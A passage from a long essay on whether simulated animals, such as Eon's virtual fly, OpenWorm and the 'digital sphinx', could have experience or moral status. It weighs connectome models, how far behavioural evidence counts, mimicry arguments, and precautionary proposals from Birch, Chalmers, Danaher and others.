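In his announcement, Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal" but said that nobody knew what its experience was. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), he said that he and his collaborators thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense" because it could smell, see and taste.

In the functional sense, tasting something means detecting it and responding appropriately, and explaining how an animal does this is one of Chalmers's easy problems. The virtual fly tastes sugar in this sense, but it hardly sees, since its vision barely affects its behaviour. To conclude that the fly has experience because it tastes in this sense, Andregg would need a theory on which such simple functions are enough for experience, and he might then have to accept that a thermostat has experience too.

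The experts who spoke to The Verge mostly discussed whether Eon had uploaded a fly. The philosopher Jonathan Birch said that nobody should ever use the phrase "uploaded animal", because even whole-brain emulation would leave out the rest of the animal. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, said that biology matters to behaviour, so Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind.

Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said that Eon should use clearly defined measures to compare the virtual fly's behaviour with real data, and pointed out that the virtual fly does not fly. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work, and said it was an open question whether anyone could upload an animal.

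Aran Nayebi, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because its map lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. He is right about the strengths, which the model estimates from synapse counts. But the model does include a predicted neurotransmitter for each neuron, used only to set whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

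Andregg replied that the fly is not a perfect replica and that uploading comes in degrees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that, by this standard, any model that uses anatomical wiring is a partial upload, including Shiu's model before Eon gave it a body. These objections are good reasons to deny that Eon copied a fly, but they do not settle whether the system has any experience of its own.

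### The male fly and its video games

In September 2026 researchers published a connectome that fills one of the largest gaps in Eon's fly. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it covers more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of an adult male. Scientists can now compare the wiring of male and female flies, and three papers published alongside the map use it to study vision, taste and social behaviour.

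Mineault thinks the nerve cord could transform simulations, because a programmer can now follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons that move the body. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes another recent map, which shows that sensory neurons are the main influence on motor neurons in the same part of the body. These connections form local loops, which longer circuits link together. The nerve cord therefore does more than relay signals from the brain, and Eon's trained controllers replace much of what it does.

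The Beat Saber fly was one of many demonstrations built on the male connectome. Other virtual flies played Doom and Minecraft, controlled a robot or traded cryptocurrency. According to Mineault, most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's own circuits.

Some simulations of a fly playing a video game put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome. The game activates certain neurons, activity spreads through the network, and the program learns which patterns of activity should produce which button presses. A sufficiently flexible program might learn this from almost any network that responded differently to different inputs. One way to check is to shuffle the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, and then retrain the program. If the simulated fly still played as well, the real wiring would not explain its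 skill.

Others change the connection strengths themselves using backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks. The result keeps the fly's map of which neurons connect, but the strengths now suit the game. Since connection strengths are part of the fly's functional organisation, this can make the model less like a fly even as it performs better.

Mineault says getting an intact connectome to run a full loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem. He welcomes the public's interest and thinks some of the more realistic experiments may lead to real science.

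### What the models have and what experience might require

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten features and found that none did well on all of them. Philosophers disagree about which of the missing features matter for experience. The table marks what a simulated animal needs, on each view, to share a living animal's experience, assuming the living animal has any. If a model lacks these features, we cannot use Chalmers's principle to infer its experience from the animal's, but the principle does not rule out that the model feels something.

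Better data could fill the gaps in the first seven rows but would not change the last three, because all four models are programs for ordinary computers. Someone who agrees with Seth's stronger view, Godfrey-Smith or Tononi can therefore rule out experience in all four without knowing how accurate they are, while someone who agrees with Chalmers or Frankish has to examine what each model reproduces.

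| Feature | OpenWorm | Zhao's worm | Shiu's fly brain | Eon's fly | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring from a connectome | Yes | Yes | Brain only | Brain only | Chalmers |
| Measured connection strengths | No | No, fitted to data | No, synapse counts times a constant | No, as in Shiu's model | Chalmers |
| Cell shapes and ion channels | In detailed versions | Yes, based on five cells | No | No | Chalmers, where they affect signalling |
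| Internal states and chemical signals outside synapses | Largely missing | Largely missing | No | Largely missing | Chalmers; Frankish, where they affect reactions |
| Learning | No | None reported | No | No | Chalmers |
| Sensing and movement in a loop | No | Yes | No | Yes, through a few chosen neurons | Godfrey-Smith |
| Widespread reactions to harm | None reported | None reported | Bitter taste suppresses feeding | None reported beyond Shiu's model | Frankish, for pain |
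| Large-scale electrical patterns in the machine itself | No | No | No | No | Godfrey-Smith |
| The animal's causal structure in the hardware | No | No | No | No | Tononi |
| A living system that maintains itself | No | No | No | No | Seth, on his stronger view |

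## Whether lifelike behaviour is evidence of experience

Nobody has built a model with a worm's or a fly's full organisation, but some models already move very much like the animals. Someone watching a virtual fly walk might take the movement as a sign that the fly feels something, but how good a sign it is depends on why the fly moves that way.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

Very simple mechanisms can produce lifelike movement. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. In one cart, each sensor drives the wheel on its own side. When a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the cart swerves right, away from the lamp. If we cross the wires, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer, as if attacking it.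 If we uncross them but make light slow the wheels, the cart turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it.

*Braitenberg Vehicles*, a page by a programmer who wrote a simulator for them, says that we might call the vehicles' behaviour aggression, love, foresight or even optimism if we didn't already know how they worked. Braitenberg concluded that it is much harder to guess a mechanism from behaviour than to invent one that produces it. Shalizi, who reviewed Braitenberg's book, says that Braitenberg made his machines gradually more complicated until it became irresistible to describe them in mental terms. All of them could be built, and engineers had made some very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

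The crossed wires completely explain why the cart charges at the lamp, so the charge gives us no reason to think the cart is angry. This explanation doesn't prove that the cart feels nothing, since Chalmers was willing to consider experience even in a thermostat. But anyone who attributes experience to the cart needs a reason other than how it moves.

### A fly trained to imitate flies

Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and Google DeepMind have made a virtual fly that walks and flies. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes its body, which has 67 parts and 66 joints and is based on microscope images of a female fly. A physics program calculates the forces on the body from the ground and the air. An ordinary artificial neural network, designed without a connectome, controls the body.

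The researchers trained the network on recordings of real flies. At each moment, the network receives information about the body's posture and motion, along with a steering command for where the body should go next. It sends signals to the joints, and the physics program computes the resulting movement. The reward is higher the closer the virtual fly's body and limbs are to the positions of the real fly's, and training adjusts the network to increase the reward. For walking, the researchers used about 13,000 clips, 64 minutes in all, and roughly a billion steps of simulation. For flight, they used 216 recordings totalling 43 seconds and supplied a basic wingbeat for the network to adjust. The flight recordings came from a different, larger species of fruit fly.

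After training, the virtual fly could follow routes it had not seen before. With further training, it used simulated eyes to fly over bumps and along a winding trench. In Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024), Vaxenburg called the network that controls it "a little brain", but no part of the network corresponds to any neuron in a fly. The virtual fly walks like a fly because a program rewarded it for doing so.

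*Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of such models, notes that virtual animals can also learn complex movements by exploring on their own, but the results may look unnatural. So if a simulated animal moves very naturally, one likely explanation is that it was trained on recordings of the real animal.

### The digital sphinx

A model containing a real connectome need not be different, as Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed in *The digital sphinx* (2026). Partly in response to the publicity about Eon's fly, they connected a model of the worm's nervous system to the body of a fly and trained the combination to walk.

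The worm part had all 302 neurons. Brunton and colleagues set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and its sign, plus or minus, from the sending neuron's transmitter. The simulated neurons had smoothly varying activity instead of spikes, like most of the worm's real neurons. The Janelia body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of the legs and body and how those angles were changing.

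The researchers sent these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They ignored what each neuron does in a worm, so a neuron that normally detects a smell might have received a mixture of leg angles. Activity then spread through the worm's wiring to its motor neurons. A second artificial network compressed the motor neurons' activity into 16 numbers and turned these into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The researchers trained this second network to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies, but didn't change the worm's connections or the random ones.

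The sphinx walked much like a real fly, with similar coordination of its joints and legs, but Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless". Worms have no legs and move by wiggling. A fly's brain is about 500 times larger than a worm's, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm's entire nervous system contains. Brunton and colleagues attribute the simulated neurons' rhythmic activity entirely to rhythmic signals from the stepping legs. They conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity".

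The video of the walk also isn't evidence that the system felt what a walking fly feels, because the system had no fly neurons. The worm's wiring doesn't support a conclusion about a worm's experience either, because its sensory neurons were responding to the wrong things.

### Whether the wiring made any difference

The journal eLife judged the evidence for the main claim of *The digital sphinx* "solid", but reviewers pointed out gaps. Brunton and colleagues had said, without testing it, that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the second network. One reviewer asked them to shuffle the worm's connections, or to replace the worm's brain with a random network or some other simple system, and see whether the fly still walked.

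Two reviewers doubted that the model was meaningless. The worm crawls rhythmically, and flies are thought to use simple rhythm-producing circuits to walk, so the second network might have adapted a real worm rhythm to legs. In that case, the worm's brain might be less useful for a task without a rhythm, such as navigating by sight. The control experiments would also help settle this.

One reviewer also asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was useless if they hadn't known it from the start. People who watch a video of a simulated animal usually don't have such prior knowledge about its model. Another reviewer suggested that a biologically meaningful solution might use only a few neurons, whereas the sphinx used many. A more direct check would be to silence particular neurons in both the model and the living animal and compare the effects.

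In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved in the work, said that even 300 neurons give a learning program enough varied activity to move a fly's legs in a reasonable way.

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came close to running the missing test on the fly's own wiring. They used a whole fly connectome to control the Janelia body. They kept the wiring fixed and trained both the settings for each neuron and the networks that carried signals in and out. They first trained the model to copy Janelia's controller, which had learned to copy flies, and then rewarded it for doing the task well. They trained three other networks the same way. The table gives the average error in body direction, in degrees.

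| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Walking at 3 cm/s in a tight turn |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly wiring | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled wiring, with as many connections per neuron | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The real wiring did best and learned faster. This limits Cowley's point, because a fly's wiring does seem to suit a fly's body, and the random network failed badly at the tight turn. But when walking straight, the ordinary network, which has no fly wiring, had an error less than two degrees larger than the real wiring's. Nobody could tell from a video whether the real wiring or the ordinary network was in control, let alone whether either felt anything.

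### Why behaviour counts for more in animals

Behaviour is imperfect evidence in animals too, since a few types of neuron can produce the worm's trade-offs. But nobody trained bumblebees to act as if heat bothers them. When a bee tolerates a hot feeder to get sweeter sugar, this may be because the heat feels bad and the sugar feels good. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch says that if a mouse behaves in a way that suggests sentience, the best explanation is that it is sentient. We don't have to worry that the mouse is using knowledge of what people find convincing.

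Suppose a programmer trains a virtual bee on recordings of real bees choosing between hot and cool feeders, and the virtual bee makes the same trade-off. Its training on those recordings explains the behaviour whether or not it feels anything.

Birch calls a related difficulty the gaming problem. In an essay quoted by YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Canada, he and Andrews write that gaming happens when a system that isn't sentient uses data made by people to mimic human behaviour likely to persuade users of its sentience. This doesn't require anyone to intend deception. Language models are their main example, but Birch gives a simpler one in Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023). Researchers at Imperial College London built a system that displays lifelike expressions of pain to help train doctors. Birch sees no reason at all to think it is in pain, because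 it only maps inputs to outputs in a very simple way.

The virtual bee isn't a case of gaming in quite this sense, since its data came from bees and nobody chose the data to persuade people. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) gives a more general account. Its standard case is the viceroy butterfly, which evolved the same wing pattern as the toxic monarch because predators treat that pattern as a sign of poison and avoid it. The pattern indicates poison in the monarch, but the predators' reaction explains why the viceroy has it, so the pattern is not enough to show that the viceroy is toxic.

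They make the same argument about a toy that says "hello". In a person, the word normally indicates an intention to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designers modelled it on human speech for children who would recognise it, so we can't infer that the toy intends to greet anyone. In general, features that suggest consciousness don't justify concluding that a machine is conscious if it has them because someone modelled them on a conscious being for an audience that takes them as signs of consciousness. This removes a reason for believing that the machine is conscious, but it might still be conscious, just as a viceroy might be toxic.

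Their definition of mimicry requires an audience. If you follow someone's route across stepping stones to keep your feet dry, you are imitating them but not mimicking them. By this standard the Janelia fly may not be a mimic, because the researchers wanted an accurate model of movement and did not need anyone to see the walk as a sign of consciousness. A video meant to convince the public that a fly lives inside a computer would be closer to mimicry. The difference hardly matters for judging whether the simulated fly has experiences, because in both cases the training explains the lifelike movement.

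Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that when two beings behave in equally sophisticated ways, we can be justified in presuming that one is conscious without presuming the same of the other. If sophisticated aliens landed, they argue, we should presume that they were conscious, because otherwise we would be strangely lucky to be among the few conscious beings in a universe full of others that behaved as cleverly. Similarly, if we have good reason to think some of Earth's animals are conscious, we should presume the same of equally complex animals elsewhere. This presumption doesn't extend to a robot designed to imitate us. They take no position on whether a being's history helps to make it conscious, and they find it highly plausible that if two beings are alike in everything that matters for consciousness, both are conscious or neither is. But as long as we don't know what matters, a being's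 history affects what we can conclude from its behaviour.

Their argument therefore doesn't cover every simulated animal. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say in workshop slides that it does not apply to AI that isn't built on mimicry. Similarly, if a program copied an insect's brain neuron by neuron and then behaved like the insect, Birch would take its behaviour as seriously as the insect's. He would say the same of virtual creatures that evolved in a simulation and began tending their wounds without any contact with a real insect.

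Even mimicry might eventually produce what it mimics. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that the obvious way to behave for long periods as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. If engineers trained a virtual fly to match everything a fly does over its whole life, including how it learns, the controller might need internal processes much like a fly's. Walking is far less demanding, as the sphinx shows.

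*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a system matched a conscious being on every empirical measure, we could not consistently use that evidence to attribute consciousness to one and not the other. This is persuasive if the measures include what goes on inside the two systems, but no existing virtual animal comes close to such a match. If they include only outward behaviour, we can consistently also use what we know about how the system works and how people made it.

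### Putting numbers on the evidence

We can make the difference between trained and untrained behaviour more precise with Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change a probability:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(behaviour | experience) / P(behaviour | no experience)

The fraction is the probability of the behaviour if the system has experience, divided by its probability if the system has none. Suppose, only for illustration, that we start by giving a virtual fly a 10 per cent chance of having experience, or odds of 1 to 9.

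The fly then walks like a real one. If training guaranteed that it would, the walk was certain whether or not the fly had experience. The fraction is therefore 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 and the probability at 10 per cent, however long the fly keeps walking.

Suppose the programmers damage one of the fly's simulated legs. Nothing in its training involved injury, but it starts tending the leg and avoiding the place where the damage happened. We judge that 40 per cent of virtual flies with experience would do this, and 20 per cent of those without. If 10 out of 100 such flies have experience, we would expect 4 of them to tend the leg, along with 18 of the 90 without experience. So about 18 per cent of the flies that tend the leg (4 out of 22) would have experience.

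The behaviour has almost doubled the probability that the fly feels something, but the fly still probably feels nothing. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to about 31 per cent if it were independent of the first, but it might not be. If one simple rule made the fly both tend its leg and walk more slowly, we would learn little from seeing it slow down once we had seen it tend its leg.

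We would also have to check that the behaviour was untrained. Real flies often stop walking to groom. If the training clips included such pauses, the virtual fly might have learned leg-rubbing from them, and the damage might only have triggered it. The fraction would then be closer to 1.

With a model built from a connectome, untrained behaviour can also be indirect evidence of experience. If the model does many things that a real fly does without being fitted to do them, that is a reason to think it has copied the fly's organisation. On Chalmers's view, a faithful copy has experience if the fly does, so someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that flies have experience should give a perfect copy the same chance, and no higher, however well it behaves.

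### Whether zombies make the evidence worthless

The hard problem seems to undermine this calculation. A zombie fly would behave exactly like its conscious twin, so any behaviour seems equally likely with or without experience, and the fraction would always be 1.

If this objection worked, a friend's scream would be no evidence that she was in pain, since her zombie twin would scream just as loudly. Few people would accept that, and Chalmers doesn't have to, because he thinks zombies probably can't exist under our laws of nature. When we estimate how many virtual flies without experience would tend a damaged leg, we only need to consider flies that someone could build, and these need not include an exact duplicate of a conscious one. Schwitzgebel and Pober's claims are likewise about what occurs together in nature, so they set zombies aside too.

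Laws linking organisation to experience would give us the fraction we need, though they would leave the hard problem unsolved. Suppose one kind of organisation always comes with experience and no other kind does. If 40 per cent of virtual flies with that organisation tend a damaged leg, and 20 per cent of the others do, the fraction is 2. The experience doesn't have to cause the tending, as long as both depend on the same organisation.

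But nobody knows what the laws are, and the fraction depends on them. According to integrated information theory, any experience in an ordinary computer depends on how its transistors affect one another, which is much the same whether the virtual fly tends its leg or ignores it, so the fraction is about 1 for anything the fly does. On Seth's stronger view, the probability that the virtual fly has experience is zero, and no behaviour could raise it. Frankish would say that if the damage also took over the fly's attention and disrupted everything else it was doing, those reactions would be part of what pain is, not signs of something further.

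Claiming that a virtual fly is twice as likely to tend a leg if it has experience therefore assumes a view about which systems have experience. The best evidence for such a view comes from people, who can report what they feel while researchers record their brain activity. Applying that view to a virtual fly means extending it from human brains to insect brains, then from living tissue to a program. Watching the virtual fly for longer would not help us determine whether either step is justified.

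## Whether a simulated worm or fly has moral status

Philosophers disagree about which features of a mind give a being moral status, so even if we knew what a simulated fly felt, we would still have to decide whether anyone could wrong it. Because nobody knows what it feels, we also have to decide how careful people should be with it in the meantime.

### Sentience, experience and Vulcans

On a common view, a being has moral status only if it is sentient. Kathleen Conlee of the Humane Society of the United States told the Harvard Political Review, for an article about OpenWorm, that any being able to experience pain, distress or suffering deserves moral consideration. Birch takes a similar view, and said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no "VIP tier" for intelligent animals. If he is right, a real or simulated worm that could feel pain would matter, however small its brain was.

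Chalmers proposes a less demanding standard in *Do simulated lives matter?*, a chapter of his 2022 book *Reality+*. He argues that experience is enough for a being to have some moral status, whether or not any of it is pleasant or unpleasant. He imagines Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens in Star Trek, who can perceive and think but never feel pleasure, pain or anything else good or bad, and it still seems wrong to kill one for no good reason.

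Chalmers thinks Vulcans have moral status but zombies, which have no experience, do not. His opponents ask what explains the difference. If zombies lack moral status because nothing can be good or bad for them, the same seems true of Vulcans, who enjoy nothing and mind nothing. Someone might answer that Vulcans have goals, and that frustrating those goals is bad for them. But zombies pursue goals in the same functional sense, so this answer works only if pursuing a goal matters more when experience accompanies it.

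*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post prompted by one of Chalmers's talks, defends a middle position. A Vulcan's life may contain nothing good or bad in itself, but it could still be worse for the Vulcan than the life it might have had. We would therefore have strong moral reasons to give the Vulcan the capacity for feeling if we could. On this view, someone who built a simulated fly with experience but no pleasure or pain might have a reason to give it the capacity for both, which would also make it possible to hurt the fly.

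Our sympathy for Vulcans may come from imagining them as clever people. In *Would you kill a Vulcan to save a shrimp*, an online discussion, one commenter noted that a Vulcan could be as simple as a shrimp. The commenter thought many video-game characters were already similar, but a Vulcan has experience by definition, and nobody has shown that game characters do. A worm that felt a touch without minding it would be a simple Vulcan, and it is much less obvious that killing it would wrong it. Chalmers allows that beings with minimal consciousness, perhaps including ants, may have only minimal moral status and so matter much less than humans.

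Neither view gives moral status to a virtual fly just because it walks like a real one. Both require experience, and if programmers trained the fly to copy recordings, the training explains its walk. If Chalmers's speculation about thermostats is right, though, the trained network may have some faint experience. It would then have a little moral status on his view, but on the view that requires sentience, it would have none unless some of that experience felt good or bad.

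### Whether behaviour could be enough

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends a position he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status.

Danaher accepts that sentience may be what ultimately gives animals their moral status, but he argues that we can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what we can. We think a dog can suffer because it yelps when hurt and recoils from whatever hurt it. If a robot consistently does the same, he argues, we should either recognise the same duties to the robot or stop treating that behaviour as a reason to protect the dog. He does not claim that pain is nothing but behaviour. Jeffrey Lichtman, a Harvard professor, came closer to that when he told the Harvard Political Review that a program that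 behaves as if it feels pain does, in some sense, feel it.

Danaher therefore says that we should treat a zombie like any other person. Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless we switch it to a track where it will kill five zombies. He thinks we should switch it, because zombies lack moral status. They disagree less than this suggests, because Chalmers stipulates that we know which people are zombies, and Danaher thinks nobody could ever have enough evidence that someone is a zombie to outweigh how that person behaves.

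Ethical behaviourism is the only one of these views on which a simulation could have moral status just by copying behaviour. But its status would be no higher than the real animal's, and there is no wide agreement that flies or worms have much. Suppose a trained virtual worm did everything that makes some people think worms matter, including crossing a harmful barrier to reach the smell of food. We could protect the virtual worm, or decide that crossing the barrier was never a good reason to protect worms. The second option is at least as reasonable, because a few neurons can produce that behaviour in the living animal.

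The main objection is that a machine's behaviour may have a different explanation from an animal's. Michael Hauskeller, whom Danaher quotes, says that if a robot acts as it does because someone programmed it to, we have no good reason to think its actions express anything that matters morally. Schwitzgebel and Pober make a similar argument about mimicry.

Danaher replies that design is not unique to machines. Farmers design animals through selective breeding, and future parents may choose some of their children's genes, but nobody would deny the children moral status for that reason. He also answers the objection that robots might fake their feelings, arguing that we use behaviour to detect faking too. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running and jumping. You conclude that he was pretending. If he had limped everywhere and complained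 to everyone, you would have no grounds for disbelieving him.

These replies show that a designed being can have moral status and that we often detect pretence through behaviour, but not that a being's history is irrelevant to what we can infer from its behaviour. A child whose parents chose some of her genes has a nervous system like other children's, and nobody trained her on recordings of crying. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the strongest version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation, in which we attribute feelings because they best explain the behaviour. If so, a virtual fly's training counts against attributing feelings to it, because the training explains its behaviour without them.

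Danaher also uses "behaviour" broadly enough to include the observable workings of a brain. By that standard, the digital sphinx does not behave like a fly, however well it walks, because its internal workings are nothing like a fly's. This broad definition makes his view more plausible, but it also means that a simulation would have to copy much more than an animal's movements.

### Treating the copy like the animal

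Emulations raise a harder problem, because they are meant to copy the workings that might produce feeling. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, accepted that the moral status of an emulated animal is uncertain. According to BioEdge, he proposed that we assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Mistreating a virtual mouse would then be as wrong as mistreating a real laboratory mouse. An experimenter who would give the real mouse an anaesthetic would presumably have to simulate one for the copy.

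The comparison is harder to apply to killing. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg as saying that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and permanently ends a being's experience and identity. But an emulation that is deleted and then restored from a backup loses only the memories it formed after the backup was made. He calls this a partial death. A virtual fly like Eon's, which cannot form long-term memories, would lose almost nothing.

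The principle also gives a copy only as much protection as people give the original. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) raises this problem for a similar proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider to give possibly conscious machines the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Birch points out that where the law does not protect laboratory rats, equal treatment would leave the machines unprotected too. Scientists breed and kill fruit flies in enormous numbers, so someone experimenting on an emulated fly would have to do very little to follow Sandberg's principle.

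### Birch's precautionary framework

Birch starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, meaning suffering that comes from an indefensible activity or a failure to take proportionate precautions. He asks whether a being is a sentience candidate, without trying to settle whether it feels anything. A being is a candidate if there is a possibility of sentience that is realistic and that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify what might harm it and design precautions. He calls a being an investigation priority if it falls short of this but further research could plausibly change that, and if human activity affects it in ways that might matter.

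He considers adult insects sentience candidates and nematodes investigation priorities. He told 80,000 Hours that he would once have dismissed the idea that fruit flies were candidates. He changed his mind partly because van Swinderen's laboratory found evidence that flies have two kinds of sleep, one somewhat like human REM sleep, and Michael Young's laboratory found evidence that social isolation disrupts their sleep.

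In Birch's view, even a complete emulation of *C. elegans* would not be a sentience candidate, because the worm itself is not one. He has followed OpenWorm since 2014, when the project put an early version of its model in a Lego robot. The robot's sonar activated the simulated neurons that respond to touch in a worm, and the simulated motor neurons drove electric motors. The robot stopped moving forward when something stimulated its nose, though nobody had programmed that response directly.

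Birch thinks that if a complete, neuron-by-neuron emulation of a fly behaved in the ways that make living flies candidates for sentience, we would have to treat the emulation as a candidate too. He accepts that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, but says we should not risk assuming that it does. In the 80,000 Hours interview he added that sentience is still more probable in the animal than in its emulation. He worries that people will dismiss the possibility of sentience in a virtual insect because it can't talk, and that researchers might then experiment on such emulations without limit.

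Once something is a candidate, Birch wants citizens' panels to decide which precautions are proportionate, with scientists supplying the facts. Suppose someone proposed that laboratories running complete fly emulations must switch off simulated injury signals unless an experiment needs them. The panel would apply four tests:

- Is the rule permissible in principle, given people's rights and shared values?
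- Is it adequate, in that it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, failing that, as far as any permissible option could?
- Is it reasonably necessary, or does it impose costs beyond what adequacy requires?
- Is it consistent with how we treat similar cases?

The rule might well pass the first three tests, but it would have trouble passing the fourth if a neighboring laboratory could injure living flies without restriction. The panel might recommend protecting the living flies too.

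None of the current virtual flies behaves enough like a fly to meet Birch's condition for emulations. But he also proposes a run-ahead principle, under which regulation should consider where the technology could credibly go as well as where it is now. He suggests licensing companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating a sentience candidate. An independent panel would review the reasons for the work, and the company would have to publicly report, without delay, any behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals.

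The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a stronger measure, a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Birch thinks the ban deserves discussion but finds its scope unclear, since few researchers believe they are taking such a risk. He told 80,000 Hours that outlawing brain emulation would be a mistake, because emulations might one day replace experiments on animals that are clearly sentient.

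### Multiplying small probabilities

Some philosophers think we should also give weight to possibilities much less likely than those Birch has in mind. Jeff Sebo argues that even a small chance that a being can feel should count for something in our decisions. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, similarly assume that a system merits moral consideration if, on our evidence, it has a non-negligible chance of having moral status. They also assume that a person can act wrongly by taking an undue moral risk even if no harm results. A demolition crew that blows up a house without checking for people inside acts wrongly even if the house turns out to be empty.

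Applied to simulated flies, this reasoning might go as follows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.3 chance that living flies feel pleasure or pain. If they do, there is a 0.3 chance that a faithful copy would too. And there is a 0.01 chance that a particular model is faithful enough. The chance that the model feels anything by this route is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0009

or a little under one in a thousand. If people ran a million copies of the model, the expected number of feeling flies would be 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = 900.

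Each of the three numbers depends on an unsettled dispute. The table shows how much the answer changes if we alter one number.

| Assumption | Living flies feel | A faithful copy would feel | The model is faithful enough | Expected number in a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 900 |
| Chalmers is probably right about organisation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2,700 |
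| Seth's stronger view or Tononi's theory is almost certainly right | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 30 |
| The model leaves out most of what matters | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.00001 | 0.9 |

The last row may be the most realistic for the models of 2026, none of which has hormones, measured connection strengths and long-term learning. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that a poor copy of a fly could have feelings of its own, which would add to the total.

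Since all the copies run the same model, in the simplest case either all of them feel or none do, so the figure of 900 doesn't mean that about 900 of the flies probably feel something. There is a 0.09 per cent chance that a million flies can suffer and a 99.91 per cent chance that none can. Someone who multiplies the probability by the number of flies treats this gamble as equivalent to 900 flies that certainly feel. Others may care more about avoiding the worst outcome, or may think that a chance below one in a thousand is too small to consider. Someone with that threshold would ignore these flies however many copies people made, but would have to consider them if the estimate rose from 0.09 to 0.11 per cent.

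It is also unclear how to count the flies. If two computers run the same program through the same states, philosophers disagree about whether there are two streams of experience or one. If there is only one, a million identical copies count as a single fly, and the expected number falls from 900 to 0.0009. Copies in different virtual rooms would have different inputs, so they would count separately. The expected number also doesn't measure how much a fly can suffer, or how its suffering compares with a person's.

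Birch objects to letting such calculations decide policy because, he says, people have their own degrees of belief about these cases but don't agree on precise probabilities. He would let a panel see the results of a cost-benefit analysis, but would not let the value judgements and personal probabilities behind it determine the outcome. Tomasik argues in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* that we partly have to choose what to count as suffering. If so, 0.3 may not be the probability of any hidden fact.

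The calculation still shows which beliefs affect the result. If you think a model is nothing like a fly, you can conclude that its expected number is tiny without a theory of consciousness. For a model that copied a fly almost perfectly, the number would depend mainly on the first two probabilities, and better engineering could not settle either.

### The costs of too much caution

The Harvard Political Review noted that giving simulated animals the benefit of the doubt about whether they can feel might encourage scientists to go on experimenting on live animals. Justin Goodman of PETA told the magazine that his organisation always gives animals the benefit of the doubt, though it had not yet considered simulated ones.

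On the illustrative numbers, a living fly has a 0.3 chance of feeling and a simulated one 0.0009, so one living fly counts for as much as about 333 simulated ones. If a laboratory replaced 50 living flies with 5,000 simulated ones, the expected number of feeling flies would fall from 15 to 4.5. A rule that protected both kinds of fly equally might prevent this replacement. But simulations are cheap to run, and if the laboratory used 50,000 of them, the expected number would rise to 45. People who favour virtual experiments for the animals' sake therefore have a reason to limit how many flies they simulate.

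Birch warns that campaigns for machines that feel nothing could do more harm than good by distracting people from the needs of sentient animals. He cites an estimate by H. J. B. Howe that about 100 trillion insects live on insecticide-treated land in the United States at any one time. If each had a 0.3 chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient insects would be 30 trillion. Someone who trusts this kind of calculation should worry far more about how pesticides kill insects than about a million virtual flies.

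### Unease about the fly demonstrations

Some people felt uneasy about the virtual flies of September 2026 without believing that the flies were suffering. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) described a "nagging feeling of wrongness" about the demonstrations that linked the new wiring map to games and other software. One put a virtual fly on the user's desktop, and another connected a fly model to Super Mario 64. Webb found it ironic that Nintendo has more intellectual property in Mario than the fly has in its connectome.

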